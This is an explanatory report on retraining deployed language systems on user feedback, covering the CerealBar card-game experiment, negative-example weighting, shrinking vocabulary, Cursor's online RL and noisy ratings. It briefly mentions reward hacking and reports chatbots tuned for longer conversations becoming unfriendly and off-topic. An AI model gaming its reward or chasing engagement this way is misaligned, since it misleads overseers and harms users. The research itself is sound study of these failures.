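# Retraining Language Systems on Live User Feedback: What Goes Wrong and How to Detect It

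## How a deployed language system is retrained on its own use

Most language systems are trained only before release. A developer trains a model, the statistical program that produces the text, on documents and sample answers that people wrote, and doesn't change it until the next version. Some developers keep training the model after release. They record the system's conversations, infer from users' reactions which outputs went well, train the model on those records, and deploy the updated model. This cycle is a retraining loop, and one pass through it is a round.

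The records cost little to collect, and they cover the requests users actually make, which a dataset prepared in advance can only approximate. But scores on the task can rise while the language gets worse. The system may repeat the words it already uses most until they displace the others (word-choice reinforcement). It may lose descriptive detail or produce underspecified outputs, which omit information the user needs to identify what they refer to. It may also raise its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure (reward hacking). Users cause further problems when they adapt to the system's faults, stop using it or give false feedback.

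### One round, step by step

Suppose a museum has an app that gives directions. A visitor asks for the map room. The app already has the route, and its model turns the route into a sentence: "Go past the marble horse and take the second door on the left." The visitor walks, and her phone records that she reached the map room. Another visitor asks for the same room, gets a different sentence and ends up in the cloakroom. That night the museum's engineers label the first visitor's record +1 and the second's −1. Training on these records makes the first sentence more likely for that route and the second less likely. In the morning the app runs the updated model, and the process repeats.

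The learning signal is the information engineers take from the visitor's behaviour and turn into a label or score. In the museum example it is implicit feedback, because the engineers infer it from where she went. If the app had asked her whether the directions were clear, her answer would have been explicit feedback, a judgement she gave on purpose. Records labelled +1 are positive examples, and those labelled −1 are negative examples.

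In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) built a similar game, in which a program tells a human player where to walk and which cards to collect. They used both kinds of feedback, comparing the player's path with the intended one and asking two yes-or-no questions after each instruction. They also point out that a −1 label applies to the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which word misled the player.

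GitHub says it may collect data from its coding assistant Copilot, including which outputs users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a chat, the user's next message is often the most informative reaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or a NO, receives a full sentence and complains. Many messages are harder to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats each log entry as a task, a response and the user's next turn, and warns that this turn may provide no reliable basis for a lasting change.

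When user reactions are scarce, developers can train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people will judge an output, and use its predictions in place of the missing reactions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes a translation system that improved significantly with a reward model trained on only a few hundred user ratings.

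A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. If two words stand at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 69% and 31%, while a temperature of 2 moves them to about 55% and 45%. Data is on-policy if it came from the same version of the model that the developer is now training, so once the model is updated, yesterday's log is slightly out of date.

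### The outputs that nobody saw

The visitor followed one sentence of directions from the system and reached the map room. Nobody knows whether she would have arrived sooner, or at all, with "Follow the blue line on the floor," because the log records only her reaction to the output she received.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever pays but nothing about the others. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees something about the situation before choosing. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) explains that a simple bandit method learns which option is best, and a contextual one also learns when it is best. In the museum, the context is the visitor's starting point and the route.

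A language system has an enormous number of possible outputs for each input. Kreutzer and colleagues count 30,000 to the power of 100 possible translations of a single text, assuming a vocabulary of 30,000 words and outputs 100 words long. The user judges only one of these, and the deployed model chose it, so the log is biased towards outputs the model already preferred.

A standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each recorded reward by the probability that the new model would produce the output, divided by the probability that the old model would. If the old model produced a sentence one time in ten and the new model would produce it four times in ten, the reward is multiplied by four. The correction has two well-known faults, which Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) encountered in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* when they tried to improve film descriptions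 using users' clicks. When there are many options, some of the ratios become huge, and a few records then dominate the estimate. And if the old model never tried an option, there is no record to reweight. Their remedy spreads each observed reward over similar sentences, which helps only to the extent that similar sentences earn similar reactions.

Ordinary product design widens the gap. Companies do not like to show customers inferior outputs, so, as Kreutzer and colleagues note, production systems usually show only the most likely one. Some variety remains because users' requests differ and the same words appear in different outputs. But if the museum's app always says "door", visitors' feedback cannot show whether "archway" would have worked better.

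### How the loop differs from training on a fixed dataset

In a retraining loop, the system produces part of its own future training data, and its users react to the retrained version. The training data therefore changes with the model, whereas a dataset that people wrote in advance stays the same however the model turns out.

The hazard in the system's own output was already visible in an early paper on retraining a system on its own use, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019). Its "self-feeding chatbot" made small talk with crowdworkers and estimated from their messages how satisfied they were. When the estimate was high, the chatbot stored the worker's message as an example of what a person might say at that point; when it was low, the chatbot asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers then retrained it on both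 collections, 60,000 examples of each. Accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a chatbot that had started with 20,000 examples from conversations between people, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that had started with 131,000.

People had written all of those new examples. Hancock and colleagues also tried adding the chatbot's own replies as text to imitate, and accuracy in the smaller setting fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the worker, it fell only to 22.7%. This chatbot selected its replies from a stored list, so the figures do not carry over to present models that compose their own. But the experiment shows that filtering for user satisfaction may not be enough to make a system's output safe to learn from.

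The users' side of the loop is harder to measure. In pilot runs of their game, Kojima and colleagues found that a poor starting system was likely to frustrate players, who then supplied little learning signal. The quality of one version thus affects how much the developer can learn for the next. Knowing about the loop may also change how users behave. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect people to offer more written feedback once they know that models learn from it.

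### Research methods in 2025 and 2026

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They began with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to classify the users' messages. Only 1.25% were praise, so a developer who relied on praise alone would have very little to train on. Messages in which the user tried again and gave some feedback were far more common, at 26.51% overall and 83.15% after the fifth turn of a conversation.

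RLHI uses such conversations in two ways. In User-Guided Rewrites, the model revises the unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, and training then favours the revision over the original. User-Based Rewards covers requests that drew no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them against a summary of the user's past preferences, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The version with User-Based Rewards had a length-corrected win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, and beat every baseline. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had a Llama model regenerate the assistant's side, so those users were reacting to answers that the trained model never gave. They also did not send the improved model back to the users.

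Kleine Buening and colleagues train without a reward model. They give the model the user's follow-up and recompute the probability of each word in the earlier answer. A word counts in the answer's favour if it has become more probable and against it if less. This gives a separate signal for every word, whereas a thumbs-down gives one for the whole reply. After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and improved on the other tests too, though the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts. Here too the logged answers came from other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was not on-policy.

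*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a method that repeatedly deploys and retrains a model. The model acts, and then the same model reads the records and writes down general lessons. A frozen copy with the lessons in its prompt serves as a teacher. The model in training does not see the lessons. It writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each word. The developers then redeploy it and collect new records.

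Performance rose from one round to the next, and two comparisons from the work are relevant to any retraining loop. On a box-pushing puzzle, training with the written lessons raised the success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training with the raw records instead raised it only to 7.8%. On a game of crossing a frozen lake, a small model that began at 7.3% reached 31.1% with lessons from its own play, but only 22.7% with lessons from the play of a larger, stronger model.

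However, *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that this kind of on-policy training yields only marginal improvement on cases where the model fails every attempt, because it has no successful behaviour of its own to build on. The feedback in Dong and colleagues' work also came from the two games rather than from human users, who can get bored, change their tastes or learn to tolerate clumsy wording.

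*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a live service. It trains an assistant while people use it, drawing on repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback. A reward model scores each action +1, −1 or 0 and turns any usable correction in the user's reply into a hint. In a test with simulated users, the assistant adapted to individual preferences within about ten sessions.

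### Products that learn from their users

In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues considered it too risky to update a production system directly from user feedback, some of which might be hostile or misleading. They advised developers to store the logs and train on them later. Companies have since greatly shortened that delay.

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the learning signal with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%, so the model learns when to make a suggestion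 as well as what to suggest.

The training method needs on-policy data, because it estimates how to improve the current model from that model's own suggestions. After each update, the logged suggestions come from the previous model, so Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions before the next training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, goes through a similar cycle as often as every five hours.

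Training on users' conversations in some form has become the norm. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic was the last holdout among the major providers until it changed its policy in September 2025. GitHub extended the practice to individual Copilot users from 24 April 2026, unless they opt out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). These policies show that the companies may use the data, but not how often they retrain or whether they score users' reactions at all, so they are much weaker evidence of a retraining loop like Cursor's.

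Cursor's published results measure task success through accepted suggestions, surviving edits and dissatisfied replies. Finding out what happens to the language itself requires running the retraining loop with real people for many rounds and tracking the words used, as Kojima and colleagues did in their card game.

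## A fourteen-round experiment in which performance rose and vocabulary shrank

Kojima and colleagues ran the retraining loop of their card game for fourteen rounds with paid players. Players carried out 44.7% of the system's instructions as intended in the first round and 79.3% in the last. Meanwhile, the instructions became shorter and their vocabulary shrank. The 2021 experiment used a very small model by today's standards, the first four layers of OpenAI's GPT-2 plus a component that encodes the map, so the percentages would probably be different for a current assistant. But the researchers had a record of what every instruction was meant to convey, which chatbot operators almost never have.

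### The game and the planner

The game, CerealBar, comes from an earlier Cornell project, *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019). Two players, a leader and a follower, walk around a 3D landscape and collect cards. Each card has a colour, a shape and a count, such as three green stars. Three cards that differ from one another in all three respects make a valid set, which earns a point and extra turns. The leader sees the whole map and writes instructions to the follower, who can take more steps per turn but sees only what lies ahead and cannot write back. A pair therefore scores well only if the leader's instructions make sense from where the follower is standing.

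Kojima and colleagues reversed the roles of the original work, in which people led and a program followed. Their program led workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A planner with fixed rules chose the cards for the next set and found the shortest paths for both players. The language model then put the follower's share of the plan into words. One instruction in the slides of their talk, *Continual Learning for Grounded Language Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), is to "go straight, past the lake and collect the three blue circle card".

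The planner stayed the same throughout, so if followers reached the right cards more often in later rounds, either the instructions or the followers had improved.

The researchers first trained the model on 7,147 examples with human-written instructions, taken from 360 recorded games between people. They kept this set small to imitate a developer who can afford little annotation and relies on the model learning mostly during deployment.

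### From a player's walk to a training label

When a player finished an instruction or gave up on it, the screen showed an overhead map with the path they had just walked, but not the plan. The player then answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they had followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct, and whether the instruction was grammatical and well written. Three rules turned the result into training examples.

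- If the player answered no to either question, the instruction became a negative example, paired with the system's plan.
- If the player answered yes to both, the instruction became a positive example, paired with the path the player had walked.
- If the player answered yes to both and had also followed the plan, the instruction became a second positive example, paired with the plan.

The second rule makes use of misunderstandings. Suppose the plan leads to two red triangles behind a pond, and the instruction is "get the red triangles". The player finds a different pair beside a house, takes them, and answers yes twice. The instruction did not convey the plan, but it fairly describes what the player did, so it becomes a positive training example for the walk to the house.

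In this example, however, nothing penalises the instruction for leaving out the pond, because the player was satisfied and so the record produces no negative example. The third rule is also lenient about the player's route. For instructions about cards, it checks only that the player selected the right ones, so someone who searched half the map before finding the triangles counts the same as someone who walked straight to them.

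Kojima and colleagues chose not to use the paths players walked as negative examples. When a player rejects an instruction, the path they walked tends to be fairly arbitrary, and the model would be unlikely to produce that instruction for it anyway.

### Why a rejected instruction needs a weight

At the end of each round the researchers trained the model again from GPT-2's original weights, using every example collected so far and passing over the whole collection 400 times. Each example pushes the model's parameters, θ, in the direction

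w · y · ∇ log P(x | s, ρ; θ)

and training follows the average of these pushes. Here x is the instruction, s is the state of the game when the system produced it, ρ is the path paired with it, and y is the label, +1 or −1. P is the probability that the model gives to that instruction for that state and path, and ∇ log P is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The weight w is 1 for a positive example, which makes the update the same as ordinary training on a sentence that a person wrote. For a negative example the weight is

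w = P(x | s, ρ; θ) / P(x | s, ρ; θ_q)

where θ_q stands for the parameters of the version that produced the instruction, in round q.

The weight is needed because training on a negative example raises −log P, which has no upper limit, whereas training on a positive example raises log P, which cannot go above 0 (its value when P is 1). If the model cuts an instruction's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, −log P rises from 6.9 to 13.8, and a further cut to one in a billion raises it to 20.7. The second cut improves the objective as much as the first, although the model would already almost never produce the instruction. A few rejected instructions can therefore keep improving the objective indefinitely, and they come to dominate training at the expense of what the model should learn from the good ones.

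With the weight, each push shrinks as the instruction becomes less likely. The instruction that has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a million now has a weight of 0.001. Since ∇ log P equals ∇P / P, multiplying it by P / P_q leaves ∇P / P_q. Training then lowers the probability, which cannot fall below zero, instead of its logarithm. Kojima and colleagues found that training on negative examples without the weight produced a largely unusable system, and they never had players use it.

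Inverse propensity scoring uses the same ratio to correct for outputs that the log over-represents, but here its purpose is to keep training stable. The researchers left it off the positive examples because any particular sentence starts with a very small probability. As training made a good sentence more likely, its ratio could become enormous and destabilize training.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same rule for much larger models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They give positive examples an ordinary supervised update and weight negative examples by the ratio, which they also cap at 1. When they trained Llama 3 8B on maths word problems, the unweighted method did substantial damage as the model moved further from the version that had produced the data. They point out that on-policy data avoids the problem because it rarely contains outputs to which the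 model assigns low probability. By the last rounds of Kojima and colleagues' experiment, however, most of the negative examples came from models several versions old.

### What changed over fourteen rounds

The long experiment included 1,445 games and 27,031 instructions and cost $2,895. An instruction counted as completed if the player visited every card location in the plan, or stayed put when the plan involved no cards.

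Every measure of performance improved between the first round and the last. Players said they had followed the command and found everything correct after 47.9% of instructions at first and 78.6% by the end. The share of instructions they judged grammatical rose from 88.9% to 99.2%, and the average game score rose from 4.5 to 10.4. The distance between the planned path and the path players walked fell by about half. Plans with several cards improved the most. The first model almost never got a player to all the cards in a three-card plan, partly because such plans made up only 0.7% of its starting data, while the planner produced them 7.9% of the time. Progress on these plans was slow until about round eight, then sped up because each success added positive examples of a kind that had been scarce.

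Meanwhile instruction length and vocabulary, neither of them large to begin with, fell steadily. In Kojima and colleagues' charts, the vocabulary stays between 100 and 260 words, and the average instruction between 8 and 12 words. Games also got longer as the system improved. Longer games contain more instructions, which should include more distinct words, so the fall in vocabulary is probably somewhat worse than the raw count suggests.

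Much of the shrinkage was an improvement, because it came from dropping the early model's frequent phrases about things that were not there. But the later instructions also left out landmarks that the player needed to find a card. The researchers connect this to a slight drop in the completion rate for one-card plans in later rounds, since the planner usually sends the player further for a single card, and a long walk is hard to describe without landmarks. Even as the vocabulary shrank, the sentences became slightly more complex for their length by one measure of grammatical structure, the average number of words that depend directly on another word.

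Kojima and colleagues note that people also shorten their language as they get used to each other. In laboratory games where one person repeatedly describes the same odd shapes to another, long descriptions turn into brief nicknames. But in *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) found the opposite when they examined 795 CerealBar games between human pairs in order of date. As the average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3, the leaders' instructions lengthened from 11.9 to 14.1 words, and their vocabulary grew from 752 to 1,070 words. Experienced leaders fitted more tasks into each instruction.

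The comparison is not exact. Dozens of people wrote those instructions, each with their own habits, and a human leader decides what to ask for, whereas the model had to describe whatever the planner gave it. Higher-scoring games also produce more text, which inflates the human vocabulary count. The comparison still rules out the explanation that good play in this game naturally calls for a smaller vocabulary.

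### Practice and longer training as rival explanations

Over fourteen rounds, players could have become better at the game or at understanding clumsy instructions. Later models also received many more training updates than the first, because each model made a fixed number of passes over a growing dataset. Either change could have raised completion even if the system learned nothing from the feedback.

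The researchers tested both in the final round. They redeployed the original model alongside a version of it trained on the same starting data for as many updates as the final model. The game randomly assigned one of the three systems to each session, and players did not know which they had.

| Task completion (%) | All plans | No cards | One card | Two cards | Three cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
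| First model, round 1 | 44.8 | 84.1 | 64.9 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| First model, back in round 14 | 45.1 | 84.5 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| First model with longer training, round 14 | 49.6 | 76.6 | 63.8 | 24.8 | 7.4 |
| Final model, round 14 | 79.4 | 99.6 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 33.0 |

(The paper's text gives the overall rates for the first and final models a tenth of a point lower.)

The original model did no better with experienced players than it had with new ones. Longer training helped with two-card and three-card plans but accounts for only about five of the 35 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the data players supplied.

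Players may have learned habits of expression peculiar to the later models, which would not have helped them with the first one. Some of the vocabulary loss may also be due to the number of training steps rather than the feedback, because long training on the same sentences can make a model more confident in a narrow set of phrases. A vocabulary count for the model with longer training would have shown how much, but the table covers only task completion.

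### Seven rounds with one design choice changed

In a second experiment, the researchers ran five systems side by side for seven rounds and collected 63,189 instructions from 3,173 games. One system used the full method, restarted from the beginning, and the other four each changed a single design choice. Each system learned only from the records of its own players.

Completion improved by similar amounts in four of the five systems. The system trained only on positive examples improved slightly less, and its vocabulary and instruction length fell faster than those of the full method. Kojima and colleagues suggest that negative examples lead the model to spread probability more evenly, which slows the decline.

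Suppose the model is choosing one word and gives "left" a probability of 60%, "right" 30% and "straight" 10%. Rewarding "left" takes probability away from the other two words, and penalising it gives them more. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows from the training gradient that, after a penalty, the alternatives gain in proportion to the probability they already had. Plausible words that the model has not used here therefore become more likely.

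Larger models behave the same way when trained on problems with checkable answers. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on positive examples only, on negative examples only, and on both. Training on positive examples only made answers shorter and quickly reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, while training on negative examples only kept entropy higher and made answers longer. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for open-ended question answering. Neither study involved live users, but together they make it unlikely that the faster loss of vocabulary in the card game was peculiar to a four-layer model.

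Negative examples are not enough by themselves, though. When Tang and colleagues trained only on negative examples, one of their models ended up producing garbled characters. Their best results on held-out problems came from using both positive and negative examples, with more weight on the negatives. In the card game, each round also brought more positive examples and fewer negative ones as the system improved, and the weight on an old negative example shrinks once the model has learned to avoid it. If negative examples do slow the loss of vocabulary, their effect should fade as the system improves.

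The remaining variants matter mostly to someone building such a system:

- One ignored the two questions and labelled each instruction by whether the player had completed the task. Completion stayed comparable, but players less often said that everything in the instruction had been correct.
- Another continued training from the previous round's model, with older examples mixed in, instead of starting again from GPT-2. It worked as well as the full method, trained faster, and may have kept a more stable vocabulary.
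- The last deployed a single model in place of the usual group of four, from which the full system picked one at random for each instruction. Average performance hardly changed, but a single model carries more risk, since in the long experiment the best and worst of the four differed by as much as 13 percentage points within a round.

A separate seven-round comparison shows why a developer would train on the system's own sentences. One system learned from its players' feedback, while another received an equal amount of additional human-written instructions, which were more expensive. The first system had the higher overall completion rate throughout, but not consistently on plans with two or three cards. The researchers suggest that feedback on sentences the model is likely to produce may teach it more, and that the human-written instructions helped less because human leaders wrote them for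 their own plans, which differ from the planner's.

### The errors that remained

To find out what was still going wrong, the researchers examined 100 failed instructions from round 1 and 100 from round 14, all chosen at random. An instruction counted as failed if the player departed from the plan or answered no to a question. Failures made up 68.5% of all instructions in round 1 and 26.8% in round 14.

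Because failures became so much rarer, the counts are misleading unless converted into rates among all instructions. The two right-hand columns show these rates, calculated by multiplying each count by the share of instructions that failed in that round. An instruction with several faults appears in several rows.

| Error | Per 100 failures, round 1 | Per 100 failures, round 14 | % of all instructions, round 1 | % of all instructions, round 14 |
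|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or extra cards | 75 | 39 | 51.4 | 10.5 |
| Wrong direction | 30 | 35 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Wrong actions or conditions | 28 | 14 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Irrelevant landmarks | 13 | 1 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Implausible instruction | 11 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Underspecification | 8 | 26 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Wrong directions show why the conversion matters. Their share of all instructions fell by more than half between round 1 and round 14, but their share of failures rose slightly because nearly every other kind of failure fell much further.

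Underspecification is the exception. Its share of failures more than tripled, from 8% to 26%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. Its estimated rate among all instructions rose much less, from about 5.5% to 7.0%. With samples of 100, the standard error of that difference is roughly two percentage points, so the true rate might have risen, stayed level or even fallen a little. The table does show that underspecification fell little, if at all, while every other kind of error fell a great deal. The slides from the researchers' talk say that errors fell in all categories, which is more than the table supports.

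There is also reason to think that 7.0% is too low, because an instruction could enter the sample only if something had visibly gone wrong. When a player read a vague instruction, found the right cards anyway and answered yes twice, the instruction counted as a success and nobody examined it for missing detail. The share of instructions left unexamined grew as the system improved, from 31.5% in the first round to 73.2% in the last.

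If, hypothetically, one in ten of the successful instructions in each round had left out something important, underspecified instructions would rise from 8.6% to 14.3% of all instructions. That is an increase of two thirds, compared with barely a quarter in the published counts. The real proportion is unknown, because finding it would have required someone to judge a sample of successful instructions against the map as well.

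### Two explanations for the shrinking vocabulary

Kojima and colleagues offer two possible causes. The first is that the system reinforced its own word choices as its sentences accumulated in the training data. People wrote all of the first model's training sentences, but by the end they had written at most about a fifth of the training text, judging by the number of instructions collected. The system also generated its instructions at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which made its rarer words even less likely to enter the records. A word that dropped out was unlikely to return, because nothing in the loop supplied new ones.

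The second explanation is that the learning signal did not reward the system for keeping descriptive detail. Players who received a vague instruction could explore until they found the card, and the labelling rules gave that outcome the same credit as a clear instruction followed directly.

In every variant, the system trained on its own sentences and the players were free to explore, so the study can't show which of these explains the decline. If the cause is training on the system's own sentences, a developer should add human-written text, but if it is the players' freedom to explore, the labels need to reflect how hard the user had to work.

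A later experiment from the same laboratory is relevant to the first explanation. In *COGEN*, Gul and Artzi (2024) used an eight-billion-parameter model in a game where one player describes one of ten abstract pictures and the other has to pick it out. The model played both roles with human partners over four rounds. In the fullest version, whenever the model picked the right picture from a person's description, it was also trained to produce that description, so it kept learning from new human sentences. A baseline version learned to describe only from its own output and a small starting set of games between people.

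To compare vocabularies fairly, Gul and Artzi had every version describe the same 2,000 pictures in each round. The baseline lost the most words. The full system lost far fewer and was also the better speaker. In the last round, its human partners picked the right picture 78.07% of the time, 17.10 percentage points above the baseline. So higher accuracy does not by itself explain the shrinking vocabulary. But the full system's vocabulary still shrank, although the researchers had thought that human sentences might reverse the trend.

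The test is confounded because the full system had more training data in total and also checked its candidate descriptions against its own interpretation of them before choosing one. A version with the checking but without the added human sentences also lost fewer words than the baseline. However, the baseline's vocabulary declined even though the game removes most of what the second explanation relies on. A listener given a vague description can guess among ten pictures but cannot walk around looking for the right one.

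## Deciding which user reactions to learn from

Kojima and colleagues had a record of what each output was meant to convey. Without one, the operator of a chatbot or shopping assistant must decide which ratings, replies, clicks and silences show that an output was good enough to train on. If the operator misjudges a reaction and a failed output enters the training data as a positive example, the same failure becomes more likely in the next round.

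### What each reaction leaves out

| Reaction | What a developer can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A rating or thumbs-up | The user was pleased or displeased | Whether the output was the reason, and which part of it |
| A written reply | Often what went wrong and how to fix it | Whether thanks refer to the result or only to the effort |
| A continued conversation | The user had a reason to write again | Whether the reason was interest, confusion or annoyance |
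| An edit the user keeps | The user found it acceptable at the time | Whether the user checked it, or found a fault later |
| The outcome of the task | Whether the user got what they wanted | How much work the user had to do to get it |

Written corrections carry the most information. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019) studies a search system that restates its interpretation of each question so that the user can correct it: "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". The user can point out a misreading without knowing the answer. But the system must interpret the correction too, so Labutov and colleagues trained a second model to do this alongside the first. They warn that without some correctly labelled examples, the second model may learn to ignore the corrections and reproduce the first model's interpretations.

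A continued conversation is far easier to record but far more ambiguous. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots that favoured replies likely to prolong the conversation with chatbots that favoured replies likely to draw a happy response. Favouring longer conversations tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while favouring joy or positive sentiment reduced both. Some of the chatbots that favoured length also asked more off-topic questions, possibly because such questions keep people typing. Annotators still rated one of the chatbots that favoured length significantly better overall than the original chatbot, so an overall score alone would have hidden the change in tone.

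### Star ratings and search queries on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examines about 148,000 star ratings that eBay users gave to automatic Spanish translations of English product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). For example, users gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the problem is that product titles made of keywords are hard to rate. The users may also have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase.

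The researchers then trained a translation model on these ratings and measured it with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. The model's score fell from 28.38 to 28.19 when the ratings were used as rewards, and it fell by the same amount when the ratings were first shuffled at random.

Training only on five-star translations worked much better, raising the score to 34.35, but training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, and the difference was not significant. Nearly all of the gain came from training the model on product titles for the first time. Without the random selection for comparison, the ratings would have looked like a useful learning signal.

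Search queries worked better. When a shopper types a query in Spanish and clicks on a translated title, the query shows which words that shopper uses. A shopper who searches for "candado" (padlock) may find a listing in which the system has translated "lock" as "cerradura". Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded individual words in a translation for matching the query. This raised the match between titles and queries to 68.1%, from 63.2% with ordinary training on the same log, and raised BLEU slightly, from 34.39 to 34.52. The queries therefore improved particular word choices, while most of the gain in general quality again came from exposure to product titles. The reward also had to be combined with ordinary training, since a model trained only on the reward would have learned to produce nothing but query words.

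### Feedback in ordinary chats

Chat users rarely leave anything as specific as a search query. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful content out of the model, and the users were praising the model to encourage it. When GPT-4o-mini was given whole conversations to search for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

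The opposite error occurs with refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model built from WildChat conversations, reports that users often react badly even when a model correctly declines a sensitive request. The reward model's developers also found that some neutral messages, such as follow-up questions, implied approval. They identified some of these by looking for neutral messages within two turns of clear praise on the same topic.

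Liu and colleagues then trained two models on such feedback. They trained Vicuna-7B towards answers that users praised and away from answers that users complained about. Its score hardly changed on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. On WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower scores, improved on both tests.

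The researchers also tried using what the complaints said. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained models on the rewrites. With data from WildChat, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already explicit, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

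In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 answers from real chats, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But a language model judge that compared the two revisions directly often chose the wrong one. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

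Their measure of a fix is weak on real chats, however. It scores whether the revision addressed the user's complaint, which favours the model that had read the complaint, and it agreed only slightly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evidence is better for answers in which the researchers had planted an error. The measure agreed well with people on these answers (0.81), and feedback still raised the share of fixes, from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model.

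Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that complaints contain information a model would otherwise lack, and that automatic judges can fail to detect the value of this information. Liu and colleagues relied on such judges, so they may have underestimated the value of the feedback. But underestimation does not fully explain their results, because scores from the same kind of judge rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench.

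A valid complaint may also be unsuitable for training because it applies only to the user who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, most other people who ask for a pasta recipe won't share that requirement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automatic filter that classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to all users who might ask the same question.

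### Why Meta did not train directly on user signals

Meta had far more user data than any of these researchers, from a service with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. After each release, the team sampled recent conversations, updated the reward models, trained a new chat model and compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, which randomly assigned users to one of the two. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much they use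 them when they do.

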